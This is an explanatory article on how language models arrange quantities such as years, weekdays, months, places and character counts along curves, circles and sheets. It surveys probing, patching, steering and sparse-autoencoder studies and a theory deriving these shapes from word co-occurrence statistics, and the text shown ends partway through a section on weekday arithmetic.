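# Curved and ordered representations of years, places, colours, numeric attributes and calendar terms in language models

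## What it means for a quantity to have a shape inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. To do this, it turns each token into a long list of numbers. These numbers encode information relevant to the prediction, such as that 1969 comes before 1971, that Lisbon is south-west of Paris, or that teal is between green and blue. When researchers collect these lists for many values of one quantity, they often find a regular arrangement, such as a curve for years, a circle for weekdays or a sheet for places.

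The model might represent the quantity continuously, so that any point along the curve is a possible value. It might just as well have a separate state for each word, with the states arranged in a sensible order. The two can look identical on a plot, so telling them apart takes other tools.

### The vector that each token carries

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. The model first looks up a vector for the token, called its embedding. Each layer then computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Layers read from it through linear maps,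 so no single coordinate has a special meaning. Rotating the whole space, and the weights with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. An activation is the value that this vector, or some other internal quantity, takes on a particular input.

One vector has to hold many things at once. The usual hypothesis is that it holds them as a sum, which Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes in a general form:

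x = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + φₘ(zₘ) + η

Here z₁ might be a year and z₂ a place. Each φ turns a value into a vector, and η stands for everything else in the text. This additive packing is called superposition. In the simplest version, every concept is a single direction, either present or absent. *Toy Models of Superposition* used small networks and synthetic data to show that a network can store more such features than it has dimensions if few of them occur at once. Features stored this way interfere with each other, so reading one picks up a little of the others.

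Chris Olah argues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a curve does not contradict this picture, because people had been treating two separate claims as one. The first is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they add to each other and grow by scaling. The second is that each feature has only one dimension. A curved representation violates the second claim but can still satisfy the first.

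To isolate the part of the vector that represents years, researchers typically feed the model many texts for each year and average that year's activations. The other terms in the sum average out, provided they do not vary with the year. If every prompt about 1850 concerns railways, for example, the average for 1850 will also include information about railways. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction in which the averages differ most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they differ next most, and so on. It also gives the share of the total variance along each direction. Most pictures of curves in this literature plot the first two or three components.

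A linear probe predicts a known quantity z from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, w·x + b. The usual score is R², which is one minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations of z from its mean. Perfect predictions score one, always guessing the mean scores zero, and anything worse is negative. A high R² shows that a linear function can recover the value, but the vectors need not lie along a straight line. For example, height is a linear function of position on a spiral staircase, even though the staircase is curved.

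A probe also leaves open whether the model itself ever reads what the probe reads. For that one has to intervene. In activation patching the researcher replaces an activation at a chosen layer with another one, say from a run on a different prompt, and lets the computation continue. The replacement can be confined to a few directions. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write this as

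h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

where h_o is the original activation, h_c the one from the other prompt, and the columns of R are the directions to swap. Everything outside them stays put.

Steering means changing an activation to see how the output changes, and when the representation is curved, the result depends on the path taken. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared two paths on questions such as which letter comes four letters after M. When they moved the activation along a curve through average activations, the output probability shifted through neighbouring letters in order. When they moved it in a straight line between the same endpoints, the probability jumped between letters that are not adjacent. The straight line leaves the curve and passes through activations that ordinary inputs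 do not produce.

The last tool, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or feature, is inactive on most inputs. Plotting the activation of a feature or a single neuron against a quantity gives its tuning curve, a term from neuroscience. Some tuning curves rise steadily across the whole range. Others are bumps, where the feature or neuron responds only to a narrow range, such as the years from about 1960 to 1975. Together, these narrow units can cover an entire curved representation if their bumps are staggered.

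### Curves, loops and sheets

Modell makes "shape" precise by defining a concept as a space Z of possible values, such as an interval for years, a circle for weekdays, or a patch of the plane for places. A map φ from Z into activation space represents the concept if it is injective, meaning that two different values never share a vector. If φ is also continuous, so that a small change in the value makes a small change in the vector, the set of all vectors φ(z) is a representation manifold. Under mild conditions, this manifold has the same topology as Z, so an interval becomes a curve, a circle becomes a loop, and a rectangle becomes a sheet.

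Researchers tend to assume continuity without testing it. They have finitely many averages, and a smooth curve can be drawn through any finite set of points. With weekdays they make the assumption even earlier, when they choose a circle for Z, because a circle has points between Tuesday and Wednesday. A set of seven isolated points would be an equally reasonable choice.

Two numbers describe the size of such an object. The intrinsic dimension is how many numbers are needed to specify a position on it, which is one for a curve or loop and two for a sheet. The embedding dimension is how many directions of activation space it spans. A circle has intrinsic dimension one but embedding dimension two, because it does not fit on a straight line.

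A loop can occupy more than two dimensions even though one number fixes each point on it. For example, the twelve hours of a clock face can be placed on an ordinary circle, with the hour at angle θ at coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). Neighbouring hours then have a cosine similarity of 0.87, where one means the vectors point the same way and zero means they are at right angles. Adding a second pair of coordinates that goes round twice as fast, (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), spreads the loop across four dimensions and lowers the similarity of neighbours to 0.68, which makes them easier to tell apart. The similarity falls to zero at two hours' distance and −0.5 at three and four, then rises back to zero at six. This dip and rebound is called ringing.

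Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, explain the ripples as a compromise. Suppose a model must keep 150 values distinct. If it places them all along one ray, adjacent values need a minimum gap to survive noise, so the last vector must be far longer than the first. If it gives each value its own direction, it uses 150 dimensions for one quantity. A curve that ripples through a few dimensions keeps the vectors at similar lengths and still separates neighbours. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by the rest, and the points settled into a rippled curve with the same ringing. As Olah suggested in the Anthropic note, the later principal components of a neat-looking curve may therefore be needed to get the distances right, rather than being noise.

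### The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues studied the most thoroughly worked case, in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, the model has to track how many characters have gone by since the last newline, though its input tokens don't come with character counts. Although a linear probe after the first layer recovers the count with an R² of 0.985, the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve. The curve is a helix in its first three principal components, and it takes six components to capture 95% of the variance. In a dictionary of ten million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, the researchers found ten features with smooth, bump-shaped tuning curves over the count. One responds between roughly 35 and 55 characters, another between 45 and 65, and the bumps get wider as the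 count grows. Two or three are active at a time, and their weighted sums reconstruct all 150 averages quite closely, with slight kinks near the feature vectors. Dictionaries of other sizes produced very similar bumps.

The model also uses the curve. Deleting its subspace at an early layer damages predictions much more where the next token is a newline than elsewhere. The researchers also took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and, in only those six dimensions, substituted the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line before the word "aluminum". Line width has a similar curve, and certain attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) rotate one curve against the other so that a count lines up with a width slightly larger than itself. The head then responds when the limit is near. A single straight axis would not allow this, since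 a linear map can only stretch or shift it.

### Four questions for any other quantity

Few quantities have been studied this closely. A plot of a neat curve proves less than it seems to, so it helps to ask four questions separately.

One test of whether the values are in order is to find the shortest closed tour through their averages and check whether it visits them in the known sequence. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) ran this test in *Spokes, not a Ring* before studying the weekday circle. A pass is stronger evidence when there are more points. Seven points allow 360 different tours, so the correct one is unlikely to come up by chance, while four points allow only three.

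Finding that a quantity fits in a few dimensions is more informative when the quantity takes many values. Any seven averages fit in six dimensions once their mean is subtracted, so finding the seven weekdays in six dimensions would show nothing, but finding 150 character counts in six is a real result. PCA is one way to measure the number of dimensions. Modell proposes another, a probe that learns which functions of the quantity a linear map can predict from the activations, instead of fixing the target in advance. Each function accounts for one direction of the manifold, and one can keep adding functions until the map can no longer predict new ones on held-out data.

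The third question, occupancy, is whether real inputs fill the space between the known values, and the answers to the first two don't help with it. The curve between two averages is interpolated, usually with a cubic spline, and Gupta and colleagues point out that it may connect separate states without meaning anything itself. They ask for evidence that intermediate activations occur naturally and that they affect behaviour as an intermediate value would. Olah's example of the first was whether "midnight on Tuesday" lands between Tuesday and Wednesday. It is important to check individual activations, because if half the ambiguous prompts land in one cluster and half in the next, their average falls in a gap that no prompt reaches. Such gaps are less of a worry for the character count than for most quantities. Probes trained to predict the exact count have a root-mean-square error of about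 five characters, so the activations for neighbouring counts must overlap heavily.

Successful patching shows that the information matters at that point in the network, but it doesn't show that the model computes with the shape. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, represents months on a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that it answers questions about them by ordinary base-10 addition. Wurgaft and colleagues report a closer link between geometry and behaviour. In their alphabet task, distances along the activation curve correlate at 0.999 with distances along a matching curve of output probabilities, compared with 0.71 for straight-line distances. However, they measured this close to the model's output, where we would expect activations to resemble the predictions they are about to become. The rotating heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku are better evidence that a model uses the shape, because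 we can identify the operation that needs the curve.

A model can arrange a quantity's values along a curve without representing the values in between or using the curve to compare them. In an invented example, a model has learned the Beaufort scale, which sorts winds into thirteen named forces from calm to hurricane. The average activations for the thirteen forces lie on an arc in the right order, two principal components capture 95% of the variance, and a linear probe predicts the force number with an R² of 0.97. But when the wind speed in the input sentences rises by one kilometre an hour at a time, the activations stay in the "fresh breeze" cluster and then jump straight to "strong breeze" at some speed. And when the model is asked whether a gale is stronger than a fresh breeze, replacing the gale's position on the arc with that of calm doesn't change the answer, because the model memorised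 such comparisons and stores them in other directions. The arc exists, but it may only reflect the fact that neighbouring forces appear in similar sentences.

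## How word statistics produce circles, curves and sheets

Neighbouring values of a quantity tend to appear in similar sentences, and this alone can be enough to arrange their representations on a curve. Superposition alone does not explain this order, because any seven well-separated directions would serve for the weekdays. Jake Mendel made this point about the circles of weekdays and months in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), where he described the ordering of the days as the surprising part.

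One explanation is that the order is already in the text. January appears near February more often than near August, and a network that compresses such regularities into a few dimensions arranges the months in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a theory that predicts the shape of the curve in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They proved it for word embeddings, models such as word2vec that give each word one fixed vector and learn only from which words appear near each other.

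### From counts to coordinates

Let P_ij be the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P_i the overall frequency of word i. Karkada and colleagues used a window of 16 words and gave closer pairs more weight. Two unrelated words would meet by chance with probability P_i·P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M measures how far each pair departs from chance:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i·P_j)

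The entry is always between −2 and 2. It is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that occur together more often than chance. A pair that occurs together three times as often as chance has an entry of 1. Unless the pair's frequency is far from chance, the entry is very close to the logarithm of P_ij/(P_i·P_j), a standard measure of word association called pointwise mutual information.

Training word2vec is roughly equivalent to choosing word vectors whose dot products match the entries of M. An exact match is generally impossible when the vectors have fewer dimensions than there are words, and the best approximation uses the top eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. Multiplying a list by M replaces each word's number with a weighted sum of all the numbers, using that word's row of M as the weights. For an eigenvector, the result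 is the original list multiplied by a constant, its eigenvalue λ. A word's first coordinate is its number in the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, times √λ. The next eigenvector gives the second coordinate in the same way, and so on.

### Why the coordinates are waves

So far this applies to any words. The shape comes from assuming that, for words that share an ordered quantity, M_ij depends only on the distance between i and j. For example, the entry for March and May is the same as the entry for September and November. This property is called translation symmetry because shifting both words by the same amount leaves the entry unchanged.

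With translation symmetry, multiplying by M acts like a blur. It replaces each word's number with a weighted sum of its neighbours' numbers, using the same weights along the whole range. Blurring a sine wave changes its height but not its frequency, so sine waves are eigenvectors. A slow wave hardly changes over the width of the blur, so it keeps most of its height. The crests and troughs of a fast wave cancel within that width, so its eigenvalue is small.

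Each frequency on a loop such as the year has a sine and a cosine direction with the same eigenvalue, and this pair is called a Fourier feature. The pair that completes one cycle a year places the twelve months on a circle. The pair that completes two cycles a year bends this circle out of its plane, so in three dimensions the months trace a saddle, which researchers compare to a Pringles crisp.

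An invented example with the seven weekdays shows the sizes involved. Suppose a day has similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours, 0.25 with days two away and 0.125 with days three away. A wave that goes round k times a week has the eigenvalue

λ_k = 1 + 2[0.5 cos(2πk/7) + 0.25 cos(4πk/7) + 0.125 cos(6πk/7)]

For k = 0, the eigenvector has the same value for every day, and the eigenvalue is 2.75. PCA removes this constant part by subtracting the mean. The other six eigenvalues come in three pairs and sum to 4.25, which is the total variance after centring.

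| Waves per week | Eigenvalue, each of two | Share of variance | Share of squared distance, Monday to Tuesday | Share of squared distance, Monday to Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.287 | 60.6% | 27.7% | 79.9% |
| 2 | 0.483 | 22.7% | 33.7% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.355 | 16.7% | 38.6% | 14.2% |

A plot of the first two principal components would show only the first circle, which holds about 61% of the variance. This circle accounts for most of the distance between Monday and Thursday but little more than a quarter of the squared distance between Monday and Tuesday. The plot therefore shows the days in the right order but makes neighbouring days look much closer together than they are.

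For months and years, Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance, as C(Δ) = e^(−Δ/σ). For years they first had to shift the values by a constant. On a loop the function also has to include the routes that go round more than once, because a mention of January near April may concern the following January. With the range scaled to run from −1 to 1 and many evenly spaced words, the nth wave has the amplitude

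a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²))

Here k_n is the wavenumber, which is πn on a loop, and σ is the distance over which the similarity falls by a factor of e. The variance along a component is proportional to the amplitude squared, so once σk_n is well above one, doubling the frequency divides the variance by about four. The slowest waves therefore account for most of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot shows a clean circle, while later components show ripples.

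Years do not wrap round, so the range has two ends, and these change the waves. The components still alternate between sines and cosines, but they no longer fit a whole number of oscillations into the range. The slowest is a sine that climbs through most of the range and puts the years in order. The next is a cosine that separates both ends from the middle. Plotting these two against each other gives a horseshoe. Any two components should trace a Lissajous curve, the figure made by plotting one sine wave against another.

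For places, the same reasoning gives waves across a map. A rectangular grid of towns would become a sheet. The slowest waves would run along the map's two directions, and faster waves would crease the sheet.

### Months, years and states

Karkada and colleagues trained embeddings for 25,000 words on about 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. They also recorded activations in Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google, on prompts such as "In the year 1776". They estimated σ from the Wikipedia counts and compared the predicted curves with the measured ones. The months formed a closed loop and the years from 1700 to 2020 an open one, in both the word embeddings and Gemma. Pairs of components of the year embeddings also followed the predicted Lissajous curves. When they treated each of the 365 calendar dates as a single word, the dates traced Lissajous curves too.

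The representations differ from the theory's predictions in several ways. "May" is out of place among the word embeddings because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when computing the principal components. The curve of years has kinks around the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers at such length that those years are not interchangeable with others. Gemma splits years into digits, and its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar, which the distance between the years cannot explain. The theory also tends to get the absolute size of the curves wrong. It assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, whereas the real matrix has about as many negative as positive ones. The theory's predictions for the relative sizes of the waves are still about right.

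The evidence on places is weaker. The 48 contiguous US states are unevenly spaced, so no formula gives their components. The researchers instead computed the eigenvectors of a model in which similarity falls exponentially with distance on the map. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, and similar patterns appeared in word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma. However, the researchers chose the similarity model's two parameters by eye and judged the match from the maps. They also set aside Gemma's strongest component, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

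### The circle without the months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the month circle comes from sentences that mention two months. They set every entry of M for a pair of months to zero, as if the months were unrelated, and then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months, again without May, still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the erased values.

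The information survives because months also co-occur with thousands of other words. "Ski" appears more often with December, and "beach" with August. Suppose each word i has a favourite time of year t_i, and its probability at time t is P_i·(1 + g(t − t_i)), where g peaks at zero. If words occur independently of each other once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

P_ij = P_i·P_j·[1 + K(t_i − t_j)]

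where K depends only on the gap between the two favourite times. In this model, translation symmetry follows from the hidden variable and no longer has to be an assumption.

The model also explains why the circle is so robust. The largest eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while pairs of months account for only 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries. Setting those entries to zero therefore hardly changes the leading eigenvectors. This robustness requires an embedding with far fewer dimensions than there are words. With one dimension per word, the embeddings would reproduce the whole matrix, including the zeros.

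In a more direct test, the researchers kept only the months and ten highly seasonal words, still with the entries between months set to zero. The months came out in order, but not when the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. As the researchers added helper words, the error fell with the square root of their number, and the most seasonal words helped more than random ones. The success with seasonal words is less surprising because the researchers had chosen them for how strongly their embeddings aligned with those of the months. Still, the failure with number words shows that extra vocabulary alone is not enough. In word embeddings, at least, the month circle is part of a structure that much of the vocabulary shares, and it does not depend on direct statistics between the months.

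### Why linear probes work on curves

A linear probe can recover a value from a curved representation because a sum of these sine waves can approximate a straight line. The approximation improves as the probe can use more waves. Karkada and colleagues prove that if the slower waves have the larger eigenvalues, the probe's squared error falls at least as fast as 1/r, where r is the number of principal components it can use. For a two-dimensional quantity such as position on a map, the guaranteed rate is 1/√r, so halving the error may take four times as many components.

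Their formula for a loop with many points gives an R² of 0.61 with one sine-cosine pair, 0.89 with five pairs and 0.94 with ten. The proof covers only ranges that wrap round, but they tested the predicted rate on the years 1900 to 2020, which don't wrap round. They fitted probes to 60 randomly chosen years at a time and tested them on the rest. The training error fell about as predicted, but the error on the held-out years peaked when the number of components matched the number of training years, which is a common sign of overfitting. Penalising large weights removed the peak.

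Word counts alone would therefore lead us to expect linear probes for years or coordinates to work well, so their success doesn't show that the model has learned a timeline or a map in any stronger sense.

### In order but not necessarily smooth

The exponential form of C has another consequence, though it is a deduction from the formula and not something that anyone has measured. If the vectors have length one, two words a distance Δ apart have a squared distance of

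1 + 1 − 2C(Δ) = 2(1 − e^(−Δ/σ))

For small gaps this is about 2Δ/σ, so the distance itself grows with the square root of the gap, whereas on a smooth curve it would grow in proportion to the gap. If σ is 50 years, consecutive years are 0.20 apart in the embedding, and years with a gap of four are 0.39 apart, about twice as far.

The formula also puts successive steps, such as 1950 to 1951 and 1951 to 1952, at about 91° to each other. The years are in perfect order, but the curve turns a corner at each one, much like the path of a particle in Brownian motion. This happens because the variance of the waves falls only as the inverse square of their frequency, so the fast waves still contribute noticeably. An embedding with limited dimensions drops the fastest waves, which smooths the curve at the finest scale, and a plot of three components drops nearly all of them.

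It is hard to check whether real co-occurrence has this sharp peak at zero distance, because no two years are closer than one apart, and Karkada and colleagues found that the exponential fit fails at the entry for a month with itself. Adding a constant to every word's similarity with itself is the same as giving each word an extra direction of its own, at right angles to all the others. The waves and their order stay the same, but each wave's eigenvalue rises by that constant. If the weekdays had a self-similarity of 1.5 instead of 1, the share of the first circle would drop from 61% to 49%. An embedding can therefore combine a smooth shared curve with a separate component for each token, and a plot of the leading components would show only the curve.

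Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, asked whether cosine similarity between activations reflects distance along the manifold. They treat small gaps differently, hypothesising that for nearby values z and z′, the cosine similarity equals g(d(z, z′)²), where d is the distance between the values and g is a smooth function that decreases at zero. If so, any path along the manifold is √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the matching path through the values. The route from 1950 to 1970 would be twice as long as the route from 1950 to 1960. For an exponential C, however, g has an infinite slope at zero and the curve has infinite length, so the two accounts cannot both be exactly right at the finest scale.

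Modell and colleagues tested their hypothesis on colour names and calendar dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small. To estimate distance along the manifold, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and added up the links on the shortest route between two points. The years were in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but later years were further apart, so the distances were not proportional to the number of years. They then replaced each year with the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910, and the estimated distances matched with a correlation of 0.99. This match is weaker evidence than if they had chosen the scale in advance, because they tried the logarithm only after the plain scale had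 failed. For the dates, the estimated distances matched those around an ordinary circle with a correlation of 0.97. The colours gave only weak support for a circle of hues.

A logarithmic scale also breaks translation symmetry, because the similarity of two years then depends on how recent they are as well as how far apart they are. The theory can be adapted if co-occurrence depends on distance along a stretched time scale. The years are unevenly spaced on that scale, like the states, and their waves are only approximately sines.

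We cannot tell from these correlations whether the curve is smooth. On a rough curve of the exponential kind, one long link is shorter than several short links across the same gap. The shortest route therefore uses the longest links available, each covering about the same number of years, so its total length grows in proportion to the gap, as it would on a smooth curve. Earlier processing had also removed some of the fast waves from the data. For colours and dates, Modell and colleagues kept only the first few principal components, and they extracted the years with an SAE that gave a low-dimensional result. They doubt that the discarded components were mostly noise, since these often showed clear structure.

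### Circles from compression and circles from computation

Word embeddings are close to a direct factorisation of the co-occurrence matrix, so it is not very surprising that they share its structure. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied a network with a different task. They turned chunks of Wikipedia text into lists of 10,000 zeros and ones that recorded which words were present, then trained an autoencoder to compress and rebuild each list, using an output function that sets negative values to zero. When the lists were compressed to 1,000 numbers, the vectors for the months lay on a circle, and a purely linear decoder could recover which months were present with an R² of 0.98.

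*Toy Models of Superposition* treated the overlap between features mainly as noise to suppress, although it noted that correlated features sometimes merge, much as in PCA. Prieto and colleagues found that overlap can help when words are correlated. The vector for December points partly towards the one for Christmas, so the presence of "December" helps the network rebuild "Christmas". If all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel around the circle and don't falsely suggest Christmas. Similarly, in 81% of the validation samples containing "Beatles", the network rebuilt the word better from the whole passage than from the word alone.

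The circle disappears when the network has enough dimensions. Prieto and colleagues made twelve artificial features with the same kind of cyclic correlation and varied the number of dimensions the network compressed them into. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. From six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs, and at twelve it gave each feature its own direction. In the Wikipedia network, the months were no longer in a circle at a compressed size where the first ten Roman numerals were still in order. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours shared structure even when more dimensions are available. Projecting everything onto m shared directions takes a total squared weight of m, whereas giving each word its own direction takes about one unit per word.

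Whether the circle survives therefore depends on how much the network compresses and what it has to reproduce. Word2vec embeddings match co-occurrence and would keep the circle however many dimensions they had, whereas an autoencoder has to reproduce the words themselves and separates them given enough dimensions. A language model's task differs from both, but it does compress heavily. Gemma 2 2B, for example, represents a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens in 2,304 dimensions.

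Prieto and colleagues also produced circles and maps that did not come from co-occurrence. They trained one network on modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) and another to give the compass direction between pairs of the 1,000 most populous US cities. Each pair appeared only once, so no two inputs were correlated. The second network still learned a map. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the positions of the held-out ones with an R² of 0.98. The network relied on these coordinates, since its accuracy fell only from 98% to 93% when the researchers removed everything else from the city embeddings, but fell to 22% when they removed just the coordinates. A network can therefore form a map because its task requires it to subtract positions.

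Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two origins apart by checking whether the arrangement follows the patterns of co-occurrence in the data. This works in their experiments because they controlled the inputs. It is much harder in ordinary text, because nearby cities are mentioned together and a model may also need their positions, so both origins would produce the same map.

### Symmetries other than shifts

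In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (October 2026) extended the theory from shifts along a line or around a loop to any group of operations that leaves the co-occurrence statistics unchanged, such as the rotations of a sphere. The components of the embedding are then the group's basic patterns, called its irreducible representations. For shifts around a loop, these are sine and cosine waves. On a sphere, they are the spherical harmonics, which come in sets of three, five, seven and so on. The set of three is the x, y and z coordinates, and the later sets vary more rapidly over the surface.

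Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor triads in 371 chorales by Bach. The operations are transposition, which moves every note up or down by the same interval, and inversion, which reflects the notes and exchanges major with minor. Assuming that these operations leave co-occurrence statistics unchanged reduces the co-occurrence matrix from 300 free numbers to 19, and the reduced matrix reproduces the original with an R² of 0.82. The theory predicts that the chords form the circle of fifths, a traditional ordering of keys, in the leading plane of the embedding. The predicted and actual positions of the chords had an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

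The other new case is the sky, where earlier work had found that several language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If similarity depends only on the angle between two objects, the representation should also contain the set of five harmonics. Storan and colleagues found this set in Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters), where the first four components mostly matched the set of three and the next four mostly matched the set of five. Five of the seven models they examined had the same sequence. The angle between two objects accounted for about half of the variation in their similarity (R² = 0.49), so much of the representation reflects other properties.

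They also looked for the source of this structure in text, where the evidence is thinner. In four guides to observing the stars, totalling 131,000 tokens, the embedding matched the true positions with a cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. But they had selected these four from 24 astronomy books because co-occurrence in them correlated with the cosine of the angle between objects, which is close to selecting for a sphere. The set of five harmonics is a fairer test, and its match was 0.39, compared with 0.27 for shuffled positions. A sample of 17 million tokens from Wikipedia had essentially no correlation with the sky, partly because most of its uses of the names had nothing to do with astronomy.

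### From word vectors to activations in context

The proofs apply to models with one vector per word, while a transformer computes a new vector for each occurrence. Some results help connect the two cases. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that, in a simplified model, training to predict the next token also organises concepts along the principal components of the training data's statistics. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tracks changes in the geometry from layer to layer in real language models. It reports that the average effect of attention across a corpus correlates strongly with co-occurrence, which may help explain why the influence of co-occurrence remains visible in these models.

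Statistics that average over all uses of a word do not capture what the model does with it in a particular sentence. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the names of the months on their own, "May" stayed out of line with the circle in every layer. When they put "The month of the year is" before each name, the distortion faded over successive layers. The model had used the context to identify "May" as the month, and a theory based on counts for the word cannot represent that step.

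Co-occurrence alone doesn't determine whether the geometry of a representation allows linear separation. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how language models represent numbers, found Fourier structure throughout, but the geometry allowed linear separation only with certain choices of data, architecture, tokeniser and optimiser. In models trained from scratch on addition, the tokeniser determined whether Fourier structure emerged at all.

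Finally, the theory makes no prediction about activations between existing words. Its sine and cosine functions have a value at every point between March and April, but only words receive vectors. The experiment with 365 dates added more words, each with its own vector. This leaves open whether activations can fall between the points for existing words, for example whether the activation for "March" moves towards April in a sentence about the last week of March.

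## Weekdays, months and hours: the circle and what the model computes with

Word statistics can explain why a model arranges the months in a circle, but they don't show whether it uses that circle. It could do so in calendar arithmetic, for example by moving halfway around the circle from August to find the month six months later, February. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) first reported that language models use their weekday and month circles for this kind of question. In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues traced the August question through Llama-3.1-8B and found a less direct method. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would with ordinary numbers, and then converts 14 into February.

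### When two dimensions make one feature

Any two unrelated features span a plane, so finding a plane is not enough to show that its two dimensions belong together. Engels and colleagues therefore defined when a multi-dimensional feature is irreducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways. The parts may be statistically independent:

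p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b)

Latitude and longitude might form a feature that splits into two independent parts, since knowing how far north a place is tells you little about how far east it is. A feature may instead be a mixture, in which some inputs lie exactly on the line b = 0 and the rest lie elsewhere. This would happen if each breed of dog had its own direction and only one direction was active at a time. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way. Points spread evenly around a circle form an irreducible feature, because a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions, and no straight line meets the circle at more than two points.

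Real activations rarely meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two scores instead. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie near any one straight line, where "near" means within a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from that line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

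A feature can do well on these scores without filling in the circle. Under the strict definition, seven points at the corners of a heptagon would count as a mixture, since a line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the inputs. The softened score is only slightly higher for these points than for an evenly filled circle. If the seven days are equally common, the formula gives them a mixture index of about 0.29, compared with 0.22 for the circle. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that most of the days and months they found sit in clusters at the corners, with nothing in between. Good scores are therefore evidence that the two dimensions belong together, but not that the positions between the days mean anything.

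### Circles in the dictionary

Engels and colleagues started by searching the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for groups of features that might share a plane, rather than by collecting activations for weekdays. Two dictionary directions can reconstruct every point on a circle, but the training penalty on active features discourages using both for every point. If more directions are available, the SAE spreads them around the circle and uses only some for each point, as Engels and colleagues confirmed on synthetic data with a ten-feature SAE. Neighbouring directions then have high cosine similarity, so grouping the dictionary by cosine similarity should collect the features of one circle.

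They applied this to layer 7 of GPT-2 small, sorting about 25,000 SAE features into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations with all other features switched off and plotted the principal components. They looked through about 500 clusters by eye and found one for weekdays, one for months and one for the years of the 20th century, each with its values in order around a circle. When they ranked all 1,000 clusters by a combination of the two scores, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Another way of combining the scores put months 105th. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component reflected how strongly the cluster was active, which also set the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

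The year cluster is harder to interpret than the other two. Years do not repeat in a cycle, and the horseshoe-shaped curve that word statistics predict for them can look much like a circle in two dimensions. Engels and colleagues ran no interventions on the years, so this cluster is evidence only about how the years are arranged.

Engels and colleagues also trained an SAE with 65,536 features at layer 8 of Mistral 7B, an open model, and looked through about 2,000 clusters. They found the weekday and month circles again, but no other cluster was clearly irreducible. They could not tell whether their method had missed other such features or whether few exist. The Mistral circles also had positions for related words, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. Because these are separate words, their positions don't show that the activation for "Saturday"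 itself can move towards Sunday. Engels and colleagues did see phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift the day's activation slightly towards its neighbour, and Gupta and colleagues have since retested this.

### Swapping the day

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them for the day one to seven days after each weekday and the month one to twelve months after each month. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored higher than all the others. Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of Llama-3.1-8B, got 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions right. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right. GPT-2 has clear circles but couldn't do the arithmetic, getting only 8 and 10 right, about as many as guessing would.

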